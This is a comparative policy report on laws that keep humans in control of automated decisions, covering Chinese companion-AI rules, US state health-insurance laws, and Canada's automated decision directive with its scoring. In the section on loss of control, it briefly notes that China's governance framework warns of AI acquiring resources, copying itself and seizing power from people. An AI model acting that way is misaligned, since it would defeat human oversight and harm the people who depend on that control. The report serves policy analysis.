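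The final measures are also less clear than the draft about who must meet these requirements. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that uses AI to offer such a service, but the final measures do not define the term. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the unclear position of the regulated parties and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Many companion apps presumably run on another company's model, so the distinction would help settle whether the app's developer or the model's developer must detect a crisis. 董 and 汪 also want regulators to consider a user's mental state when identifying vulnerable people, since the present categories rely on age. A depressed thirty-year-old is covered by the general crisis provisions but not by the extra protections for minors and older people.

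The final measures are narrower than the draft. They cover only "continuous" emotional interaction and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, provided these do not involve such interaction. Companies still have to decide when an ordinary assistant has become a companion. Before the final text came out, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a test under which a system would have to meet two of three criteria: it recognises the user's emotions, it changes its output accordingly, and it shows a structured empathetic style. Under a test like that, a chatbot that was exempt while editing a letter could become subject to the rules a few minutes later, when the user began to talk about a divorce.

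### What users lost in July 2026

China's largest AI companies responded to the measures by removing features. ByteDance's Doubao and Qwen, which has around 166 million monthly users, announced in early July that they would shut down the AI personas that users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done this on June 30. Some users had modelled their personas on dead relatives or partners, and others had talked to one every day for two years and thought of it as a lover. They had about ten days' notice. Some parents said they were relieved.

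The measures did not require companies to remove personas for adults. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and they prohibit providers from pandering to users to the point of causing dependence or damaging real relationships. Adults may still use companion services, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where personas remain available. The companies seem to have decided that removing personas from a general assistant was safer than working out which personas encouraged dependence.

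So a rule partly meant to protect users' independence led companies to override their choices. Users did have some rights. Article 20 requires advance notice when a provider ends a service, but sets no minimum period. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, though they could not keep the persona itself. They could also complain under Article 21, but the company that had made the decision would consider the complaint.

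It is uncertain whether users are safer. Just Security notes that smaller apps kept running, so people may have moved to services that attract less scrutiny. On Maoxiang, minor mode leaves only four personas, including a physics teacher and a homework helper, but the July 2026 privacy policy provided only that the app "may" require age verification. The safety assessments that companies must file cover crisis response, hours of use and complaints, but have no separate category for emotional dependence, the harm the measures most distinctively address.

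### Ethics norms and expert review

China also has AI ethics documents, which cover human control much more generally than these service rules. In September 2021, a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI. Under these norms, people should have full power to make their own decisions, and should be free to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from an interaction or stop an AI system at any time.

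The norms are advisory, and it is not clear who holds the last of these rights, the right to stop a system. A user can close a chat window, but only the operator, or an official with authority over the operator, can shut down the system for everyone else. If "people" means humanity in general, the operator's ability to stop the system is enough. If it means each person the system affects, then a person should be able to halt a bank's software while it is making a decision about them, which would be close to the right of refusal in Article 24. The companion measures make the right to withdraw binding for one kind of service, but none of the binding rules described here lets an individual stop a whole system.

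The science and technology ethics review measures, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing sensitive research to have an ethics committee review it. For listed projects, outside experts must then examine the committee's conclusion. The list covers both concerns of Chinese AI regulation, as it includes highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes.

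Expert re-examination differs from having a recruiter or moderator check a system's outputs, because the experts review a project while its developers can still change the design. They could ask, for instance, whether a driver would have time to take over from an automated vehicle, but they won't be there to intervene when the vehicle makes a mistake. The arrangement gives control first to the developer's own committee and then to experts organised by the authorities, and it gives no role to the people the system will affect.

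In 2026 ten departments issued trial ethics measures specifically for AI. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) gives April 2 as the date of both publication and entry into force, while Latham & Watkins date the measures to March 20. The measures require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and conduct reviews, with expert review for some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues say the measures turn abstract principles into procedural requirements that someone can carry out and check. That makes them considerably firmer than the 2021 norms, although they require a review rather than a person in charge of the running system.

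### Loss of control, from framework to statute

Since 2024, China's broadest statements about keeping AI under human control have appeared in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is advisory. Version 1.0, from September 2024, treated loss of control mainly as a future danger, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. It also advised organisations using AI in important sectors not to rely on it entirely for decisions, to record the cases in which people reject its output, and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. Recording rejections is a good idea because a reviewer who never rejects anything may not be checking the output, but few binding rules require it.

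Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles. It also said that organisations in general should design and run AI with human control at critical stages, which had previously been a precaution for certain users.

Some of the framework's advice has led to binding rules. Version 2.0 identified dependence on human-like AI as a risk, and the CAC published its draft on AI companions about three months later. Singer and Sheehan say the draft responded to the framework's concerns. The recommendation on final decisions is still not binding, and its wording varies. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents give the final decision to the user, while version 2.0 reserves it for "humans", which could equally mean the company's staff.

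The amended Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main statutes, has covered AI since January 1, 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a firmer basis for further rules, but it does not require companies to appoint a supervisor, install a stop button or let users reach a person. For now, companies' binding duties on human control come from the service rules, the ethics reviews and the Personal Information Protection Law.

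### User protection or content control

The regulators' own statements offer some support for the argument that these rules chiefly serve content control. When the CAC explained the 2022 provisions, it listed the dangers of algorithms to "ideological security" alongside those to fairness and users' rights, according to a commentary that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in translation. Regulators also tied algorithm filing and security assessments to influence over public opinion, and manual intervention to mainstream values. They weakened at least one protection by dropping an earlier draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final version, as DigiChina's comparison shows.

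Singer and Sheehan contrast China's top-down administrative enforcement with California's companion chatbot law, which lets users sue for damages. A Chinese user can complain about a companion app, but regulators decide whether to inspect it, summon its managers or close it. If regulators care more about political content than about wrongful account closures, the company also has a strong incentive to staff its moderation team before its appeals team.

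Those who see the rules as protecting users can point to many that have nothing to do with politics, such as those requiring an easy exit from a chatbot, requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use, or banning unfair pricing. None of these is needed for censorship. 辛艳艳 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the companion draft with the laws of New York and California. The American approach, 辛 argues, treats AI as a neutral tool, lets adults decide how attached to it they become, and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach starts from the view that users are vulnerable and that designers should build social values into the product. On that view, a user who cannot stop talking to a chatbot already has little control, and a company that interrupts the conversation may restore some of it.

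The weakness of this argument is that the regulator also decides which values the designers build in. The same article of the companion measures prohibits both emotional manipulation and "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's version. A company has to build one moderation system to enforce both, and a user cannot opt out of the second prohibition while keeping the first.

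The content-control account better fits the manual intervention and review duties of 2022 and 2023, because they focus a company's staff on what the public may see. It does not fit Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, and it explains only part of the companion measures, which require a safety assessment for every new service, whatever its influence on opinion. Singer and Sheehan likewise see the companion draft as moving well beyond the early focus on internet content. Users have gained most where their interests match the state's, as in preventing addiction, fraud and suicide. Where those interests conflict, such as when users want to read or write something the authorities consider harmful, users can switch off personalisation, leave or complain, but they cannot overrule the moderator.

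## Decisions reserved for licensed professionals: US state health care laws

South Korea requires companies to supervise high-impact AI but does not stop the software from making the decision. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen US states that now have rules on AI in health insurance decisions. Most of them allow only a person to refuse to cover care because it is not medically necessary.

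### How insurers review care

In utilization review, an insurer decides whether the care a doctor requests is medically necessary, and therefore whether to pay for it. According to the National Law Review, the purpose is to avoid paying for unnecessary services. The review can take place before treatment (prior authorization), during it (for example, when a hospital asks to keep a patient for another night), or after the bill arrives. Insurers often hire outside companies to do this work, and most of the state laws cover those companies too.

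Suppose a doctor requests a knee scan for a patient. The insurer compares the request with its clinical criteria, which might call for six weeks of physiotherapy first. Software could extract the facts from the patient's records, compare them with the criteria, approve the scan, recommend a refusal, or send one itself.

The states mostly do not restrict automatic approvals, presumably because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave the patient without treatment. Washington expressly lets algorithms process and approve requests. But if software approves the easy cases, the insurer's doctors review only the remaining ones. They may assume from the start that something is wrong with a request if they know the software did not approve it.

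### California's SB 1120

Several other state laws are modeled on California's, which has been in force since January 2025. Its main provision, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity". The words "in whole or in part" refer to the reason for the decision, not to how much the software contributed to it. If an insurer refuses a knee scan partly because it seems unnecessary and partly because of the plan's terms, a licensed professional must make the decision. If the plan simply excludes such scans, SB 1120 does not require a professional to review the request.

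The decision must be made by a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues". That person does not have to be a specialist in the same field. An insurer could reasonably argue that a general physician is competent to judge a request for a knee scan, but would find it harder to argue this for a rare cancer drug.

That person must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. SB 1120 does not set a minimum time for this review or require the reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the software's output.

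Another clause requires the software to base its determination on the patient's own records and circumstances, and not solely on data about a group. The software must not discriminate unlawfully or "supplant" providers' decision-making. The insurer must periodically review the software's results and let the state inspect the software. The clause regulates how the software reaches determinations even though the software may not make them. The most sensible reading is that the software may reach a conclusion and pass it to the professional, who can agree and sign the refusal.

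Automatic approvals are probably lawful. One sentence of the statute says that only a professional may make "a determination of medical necessity", which could be read to include approvals. But that sentence refers back to an older-style rule that covers only denials and modifications, and a separate clause implies that the plan's ordinary staff can give approvals.

The ban on delay is harder to interpret. It more plausibly covers software that holds up a request beyond the ordinary review than software that puts a request in a doctor's queue. Queuing a request is slower than approving it at once, but if that counted as delay, insurers could hardly use software to sort requests at all. A plan normally has five business days to decide after receiving the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health.

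When a health plan in California refuses care, its written notice to the requesting doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can call that person and ask what in the file led to the decision, which could reveal that the reviewer had not read it. South Korea's published contact is the supervisor of a system, who may know nothing about a particular case.

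The state can impose an administrative penalty for each failure to comply, though the statute does not set the amount. A willful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime (California Legislature, 2025).

### Sole basis or any part

The other states differ mainly in how much they let software contribute to a refusal. Four of them bar refusals based on AI alone. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) uses the same phrase, while Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) uses "sole means". Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) prohibits denials based "solely" on an AI system's output without a professional's review and approval.

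Besides banning AI as the sole basis for a denial, these laws require a qualified person to make or approve it. The ban would be weak without that requirement, because a clerk could comply by clicking to approve the AI's decision. Iowa's law has the strictest expertise requirement. If a physician requested the care, the reviewer must be a physician in the same or a similar specialty who has the training to treat the condition.

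Arizona and Utah instead regulate how the reviewer reaches a decision. Under Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) has similar wording about judgment and reliance, but allows a reviewer who does not know the condition to consult a specialist. Arizona's act never mentions AI, so it applies equally to a director who copies an AI system's recommendation and one who copies a contractor's. The earlier House-passed version of Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have barred insurers from using AI to deny such claims.

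California, Maryland, Alabama and Georgia focus on who makes or issues the decision. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) provides that software "may not deny, delay or modify" health care services, but it also requires insurers to tell the state each quarter whether they used such a tool "in making the adverse decision". That reporting duty would make little sense if any use of AI in a denial were illegal, which supports reading California's similar ban as allowing AI to make recommendations. Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) expressly lets AI "participate in decision-making processes", provided that a clinical peer takes part in a human review before any denial goes out.

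Texas has the strictest wording. The final text of its act from the Texas Legislature forbids using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", with an exception for administrative support and fraud detection. A doctor who refuses a knee scan because software recommended refusal has arguably let the software make part of the decision, because the act's definition of an automated decision system includes algorithms that only suggest or recommend.

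The bill's history supports the opposite reading. An earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from even suggesting, recommending or assisting in a denial, but legislators removed those words from the ban. The sponsor's statement of intent, in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), also describes a ban on AI as the "sole basis". An insurer could cite both to defend having a doctor read a recommendation and then decide. But the word "partly" must have some effect, so a cautious Texas insurer would not show its reviewers recommendations to deny.

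Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) has the most detailed penalties of the 2026 laws but requires little proof of compliance. An authorized representative can satisfy its main requirements by attesting to compliance, based on reasonable reliance on the insurer's policies and vendors.

| State and start date | Decisions covered | Who must decide | May AI contribute? | Penalty in the act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
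| California, January 2025 | Denial, delay or modification for medical necessity | Competent licensed physician or health professional | Probably, by recommending | Administrative penalties; willful violation by a plan is a crime |
| Texas, plans from January 2026 | Findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | Not stated in the new ban | No part in making the denial; effect on recommendations disputed | None |
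| Maryland, October 2025 | Denial, delay or modification in utilization review | Health care provider, under existing law | Apparently, with reporting | None |
| Nebraska, signed June 2025 | Adverse prior authorization decisions | Physician, or clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Yes, but not as sole basis | None; state may audit |
| Arizona, after June 30, 2026 | Medical necessity denials of claims and prior authorization | Medical director | Yes, but not as sole source relied on | None |
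| Washington, June 2026 | Medical necessity denials of prior authorization | Licensed physician or health professional | Yes, but not as sole means | None in the AI provisions |
| Iowa, AI rule July 2026; reviewer rules January 2027 | Denial or downgrade of prior authorization; AI rule also covers delay | Physician in a similar specialty, or clinical peer | Yes, including initial review | Insurance-law remedies; suspension for a pattern of violations |
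| Alabama, October 2026 | Denial, delay or modification of prior authorization for medical necessity | Licensed physician or competent health professional | Yes | Corrective plan; for repeated patterns, fine up to $5,000 or loss of certificate |
| Colorado, January 2027 | Medical necessity denials | Competent licensed or regulated professional must approve | Yes, but not alone | None |
| Georgia, January 2027 | Adverse determinations | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Yes, expressly | None |
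| Utah, January 2027 | Adverse preauthorization decisions on necessity | Person who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Yes, but not as sole source relied on | None |

"None" means that the act itself adds no penalty. State insurance regulators may still have general powers to punish a violation.

### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, press reports described doctors at the insurer Cigna signing denials in about 1.2 seconds on average. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so the reasons for such a denial would have to come from somewhere else, such as software or a colleague's earlier work. Would this practice be legal under these statutes?

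Signing at that speed would probably break California's law, because the reviewer could not have considered the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's circumstances in that time. Washington requires the same three things. A reviewer who signs that quickly also seems unable to meet Arizona's requirement of individual review and independent judgment, or Utah's rule on independent judgment if the reviewer has not consulted a specialist.

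Nebraska and Iowa are weaker on this point, despite their strict qualifications for reviewers. On appeal, both require a reviewer to consider the known clinical aspects of the case, but neither has an equally explicit rule for the first denial. In Iowa, the reviewer must sign a statement of specific reasons, and the insurer must attest to the reviewer's specialty and training. A well-qualified specialist could sign a letter someone else had prepared and still appear to comply. A court might decide that someone who signs without reading has not made a decision, but the patient would have to argue for that interpretation.

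Both states let the requesting provider discuss a denial with a reviewer. In Nebraska, that reviewer must be the physician or peer responsible for the decision, so that person would have to explain it, but only if the provider asked.

Colorado requires "human review and approval", and Georgia requires a review in which a clinical peer "participates". A quick signature would clearly count as approval and perhaps as participation, but hardly as a review. In Maryland, an insurer could argue that a doctor, not the software, denied the care. The state could respond that the software had in effect replaced the provider's role, which the act also forbids.

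Texas would have to show what the software did, but would not need to measure how long the doctor spent checking the requests. If the software had selected which requests to refuse, it would arguably have made those decisions at least partly, however carefully the doctor checked them.

Whether these requirements apply could also depend on the type of software. California covers any "software tool", so its law would apply even to a simple program that compared diagnosis codes with a list. Such a program would fall outside Alabama's definition of AI, which requires a system that can improve with experience, but Alabama still requires a professional to make every denial for medical necessity. Colorado's review requirement is tied to the output of an AI system, so whether it applied could depend on whether the program counted as AI.

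Even under the stricter laws, a regulator would need evidence of what the reviewer did. Texas and Nebraska can audit insurers' systems at any time, and Colorado requires audit logs, which might show when a doctor opened and closed a file. Utah requires insurers to report average and median decision times, but these include the time a request spent waiting. A doctor could spend one second on a request that had waited six days. Washington insurers must report the percentage of denials that AI aided, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Regulators could use that percentage to decide where to look, but it wouldn't show whether anyone read the files.

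Insurers' incentives may matter as much as their software. Nebraska prohibits paying a utilization review company based on how many requests it denies, and the company may not reward or punish its reviewers on that basis. The state also treats a request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, so an overworked reviewer cannot refuse care by leaving a request undecided. A company could still set a daily quota of decisions high enough to encourage reviewers to accept the software's recommendations.

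### Reasons for reserving the decision

One of the two main reasons supporters of these laws give for requiring a professional concerns understanding. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, said in a statement published by Senator Becker's office that AI has a place in health care but should never replace a physician's expertise and compassion. This argument is stronger when applied to the doctor treating the patient than to the insurer's reviewer, who may never meet the patient and may know the case only from the same file the software read.

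The other reason is accountability. Colorado's legislature declared that clinicians who deny care should be accountable and able to exercise professional and ethical judgment. This argument applies even if software reads records as well as clinicians do. A professional can lose their license, and the doctor who requested the care can challenge the professional's reasoning. But if an insurer gives its doctors too little time to read the files, those doctors may be blamed for decisions they had little chance to make.

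At least some insurers have accepted legal limits on AI. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska worked with the state's hospital and medical associations on LB 77 and welcomed it, citing both physician review and faster digital processing as benefits. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists the insurers' trade association as "FWA", apparently meaning favorable with amendments. Insurers have a reason to accept laws like Nebraska's, which let them keep most of the savings from automation as long as they employ enough doctors to handle the refusals.

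### Patients outside the state laws

These statutes generally do not govern Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits. According to RISE, federal rules in effect since 2024 require those plans to base medical necessity decisions on the individual's circumstances rather than an algorithm's output for a population, and to have a clinician review denials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lets the plans use AI to assist if the tools account for the patient's condition and treatment recommendations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). CMS declined to add further AI rules for 2026. Its WISeR prior authorization pilot also includes clinician review.

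The federal rule for Medicare Advantage plans resembles California's law more than Texas's. A Texan with a commercial plan could argue that software had illegally made part of the decision to deny care. If the same person were in a Medicare Advantage plan, they would have to argue that the plan had ignored their individual circumstances or that no clinician had reviewed the case.

Poorer patients can also have less protection. SB 1120 applies to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, California's public program for people on low incomes, only if the state obtains the necessary federal approvals and federal funding is not put at risk. Washington's legislature said that publicly insured residents deserve the same protections as people with commercial insurance, but it called for extending the act to their managed care organizations "as soon as feasible".

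### Billing codes and therapy

Two states have extended human review to downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a cheaper billing code than the one the doctor submitted. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2028 allows software to flag a claim but requires a person to make or review every decision to downcode it, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding claims solely on the basis of AI without a health professional's review. The patient may already have received the treatment when a claim is downcoded, so the immediate loss falls on the doctor or hospital.

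Illinois went further in 2025 by limiting AI in therapy. Its limits reserve the service itself for licensed professionals, rather than a single decision about it. An insurance reviewer can in principle check software's analysis before refusing to cover a scan. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so a professional who reviewed the transcript afterwards could not change what the patient had already heard.

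Starting in January 2027, Colorado's 2026 act bars insurers from covering psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a patient, and bars the state's Medicaid and children's health programs from paying for it. The act does not itself prohibit AI therapy, so a patient could still pay for it privately. Human therapists can still use software for billing, records and video calls.

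## Rules for governments' own use of AI: Canada's directive and US federal guidance

Under the US state health care laws, only a person may decide to refuse payment for care, whatever software the insurer uses. Canada's federal government sets its requirements separately for each system. A department answers a questionnaire about its software, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision.

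The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, introduced Canada's rules in 2019 in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments had until April 2020 to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. The US government gave its agencies similar orders in two memoranda, from 2024 and 2025, but these let each agency decide how much a person must do.

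### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies when an institution uses software to make or support an administrative decision, which is a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include who may enter Canada, who receives a benefit and whether a company may sell a new drug.

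The directive covers software that makes or supports a decision, whether or not it is AI. This includes tools that summarise an applicant's file for an officer or estimate the likelihood of fraud. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends, a possibility that South Korea's tests leave open. The guide also lists résumé-screening software that picks candidates for interview. If Derek Mobley had applied to a Canadian department that used such software, the department would have had to assess it and publish the results before using it.

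The directive does not cover several important institutions and systems. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, because of the agency's governing statute. It binds the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. It also excludes national security systems, although the Government of Canada asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Software from before April 2020 is exempt until a department significantly modifies it, and routine retraining of a model does not count as a significant modification. An old system could therefore keep affecting people's applications for years without an assessment. The directive does not apply to private companies either, and a bill that would have regulated them lapsed in January 2025.

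The guide also excludes software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. This is sensible where the law leaves no room for judgment, but a department can be wrong about whether it does. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, simple income averaging produced unlawful welfare debts. A Canadian department that made the same mistake might never fill in the questionnaire.

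### How the questionnaire sets the level

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage the risk.

The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52. The remaining risk questions cover the project (up to 22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

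A department then calculates its level in three steps:

1. Divide the mitigation score by 77.
2. If the result is below 80%, keep the raw impact score. If it is 80% or more, deduct 15% from the raw impact score.
3. Express what remains as a percentage of 169 and find the band it falls into.

The table lists the duties for each level from an appendix to the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, along with the current score bands.

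| Level | Score | Human part in the decision | Staff training | Outside expert review | Who approves the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None required | None | None | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | None required | Documentation | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | Set points for human intervention; a person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
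| IV, very high | 76–100% | Same as Level III | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board has amended the directive since 2023, but the rule on final decisions still seems to be in force. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper on legal infrastructure for AI, says that a human must still make the final decision at the two highest levels.

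The most important distinction for human oversight is between Levels II and III. Software can refuse an application with nobody involved up to Level II, but an official has to make the decision from Level III upward.

### How one point can remove the human decision

Suppose a department plans to use software to decide applications for a disability benefit. Its answers score 90 out of 169 for risk (53%) and 61 out of 77 for mitigation (79%), and the mitigation score is just too low for the deduction. The system is therefore at Level III, so an official must make every final decision.

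If the department consults one more group, it earns one more mitigation point. This brings its mitigation score to 80%, so it can deduct 15% of 90, or 13.5 points. The remaining 76.5 points are 45% of 169, which lowers the system to Level II. The software may then refuse applicants by itself, even though neither how it works nor how a refusal affects an applicant has changed.

| Answers | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Deduction | Final score | Level | Must a person decide? |
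| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90 | 61 (79%) | None | 90 (53%) | III | Yes |
| One more mitigation point | 90 | 62 (81%) | 13.5 | 76.5 (45%) | II | No |
| Six fewer risk points | 84 | 61 (79%) | None | 84 (50%) | II | No |

The same thing would happen to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99. The deduction has a larger effect at the top of the scale, where a system with strong mitigation would need about 151 of the 169 risk points to stay at Level IV. If it dropped to Level III, a person would still make the final decision, but the department's deputy head could approve the launch instead of the Treasury Board.

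The deduction is defensible because it rewards departments for work that protects people, such as keeping an audit trail or setting up a way to challenge decisions, and a system with those safeguards is probably less dangerous. But most of these safeguards cannot replace an official reading the file. A privacy assessment does not help an applicant whose medical report the software misread, and a way to challenge decisions helps only applicants who use it.

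A department could also get the result in the third row of the table by not knowing the answers to some questions, which would be worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions, however, a department that did not know how a vendor's algorithm reached its results could score lower than one that knew and answered truthfully. If such gaps lowered its score by six points in this example, the department would no longer need an official to decide.

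The weights are also odd. A system could receive the maximum score for its impact on people, the type of decision and the project itself, and still have only 82 points, or 49%, which would put it at Level II unless it also scored points for its data, algorithm or design. Any real system would probably score some points there, since it must use some data. Still, the requirement for a human decision depends heavily on technical features of the software, even though an applicant wrongly refused a benefit suffers the same loss however many databases the software used.

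### What the official has to do

At Levels III and IV, the directive is stricter than South Korea's law, which requires a supervisor for the system but lets the software decide. It is less specific than California's SB 1120, which specifies what the reviewer must consider before refusing care. The directive's 2023 text doesn't state what an official must read or how long the review should take. An official who approved a refusal after one second, as doctors at Cigna reportedly did, would still formally have made the final decision.

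The training rules offer some protection against this. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, employees must learn enough about a system's design and function to review, explain and oversee it. An official who understands why the software tends to misread a certain kind of medical report is better placed to disagree with its results. But training does not give that official more time, and if a department introduced the software to clear a backlog, its officials would be under pressure to accept the results quickly.

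At every level, departments must test a system for bias before launch, monitor its results and tell people about any existing way to challenge a decision. This last duty does not create a new right to human review, so the directive does not add an internal appeal if the law governing a benefit provides none.

Canada's Employment Insurance program, which pays benefits to people who lose their jobs, has published an assessment of a machine-learning system at the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put the system at Level I. The department therefore had no duty to tell claimants about the system in advance or to obtain an expert review. Officers do recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file, which in effect adds a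 form of review, but only for people who think to ask.

### Who checks the score

The official responsible for the assessment is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that wants the software. A lower score can spare that program requirements for human decisions, outside review and higher approval. This incentive can influence even an honest official, because many of the questions call for judgement and a few points can change which requirements apply. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the Canadian process relies on self-assessment, as do comparable tools from Dubai and a university in Ghana.

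Outside experts provide the main check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviews by academics, experts from other governments, civil society researchers and outside vendors. But a system at Level I needs no outside review, so no expert has to see the assessments that most need checking for an implausibly low score. One review at Level II would at least give an expert the chance to object that the system belongs at Level III.

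Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they must confirm that the answers describe the system they built. They must also publish the final results, so a journalist or a lawyer can recalculate the score, though an outsider usually cannot tell whether the answers were right.

The directive has no fines and no outside regulator. The Treasury Board can take measures under the Financial Administration Act against a department that does not comply, and its general compliance framework includes consequences for individuals. A department seeking an exemption from a requirement must apply to a government-wide board that reviews technology plans. This is stronger than letting the department exempt itself, but it works only when the department admits that the requirement applies.

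The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes assessments for veterans' benefits, applications to sponsor refugees privately, and the border agency's Remote Reporting program, whose entry lists facial recognition as a keyword. It is hard to know how many assessments there should be. In 2025 a Treasury Board official, Kara Beckles, said there was no "full and complete list" of the government's AI uses, Global News reported. That November, the government published its first AI register, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). That total does not show how many assessments departments must complete, because some of the registered systems are still at the research stage and the directive covers only those involved in administrative decisions.

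The register also contains little about what people do with the systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency. The entries described the technology in detail but regularly left out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run the systems. Calling a system "internal" also doesn't reliably show whether the directive applies, because a tool that only officers see can still summarise a refugee's file for the officer who decides the case.

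Das and colleagues found that a reader of the register could not tell whether officials were exercising judgement. They studied the register rather than the systems, so they could not show that officials were failing to do so. The government consulted the public on improvements to the register between January and March 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The most useful addition would probably be each system's impact level and a link to its assessment, since a reader could then see which entries had neither.

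### Changes to the directive

The Treasury Board has mostly responded to criticism by widening the directive's scope and requiring more disclosure. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that in April 2023 the Board extended the rules to internal services, including decisions about federal employees, and required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launching a system. Participants in the consultation for the directive's review, 65% of them from the federal government, had also asked for stronger oversight and a public register.

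For the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* invited feedback on proposed changes. The amended directive has two reporting requirements, up from one in the 2023 version, and departments must now approve their updated assessments as well as review and update them. The questionnaire has also grown from the 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions in an earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Even with these changes, a good mitigation score can still remove the requirement for a human decision.

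AIGS Canada, an AI safety organisation, went much further in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It called for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It compared these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. Such safeguards are easier to defend for a Level IV system, whose effects the directive describes as irreversible, than for software that sorts routine claims, where they would be excessive.

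### US federal agencies: from M-24-10 to M-25-21

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets the rules for how those agencies use AI. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, created two classes of AI, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and set minimum practices for both. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which merged the two classes into one called high-impact AI.

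AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This test is narrower than Canada's. Canada's directive covers software that summarises a benefit application for an officer, but a US agency could argue that the officer's own reading was the principal basis for the decision. That argument would be weaker if the officer read only the summary.

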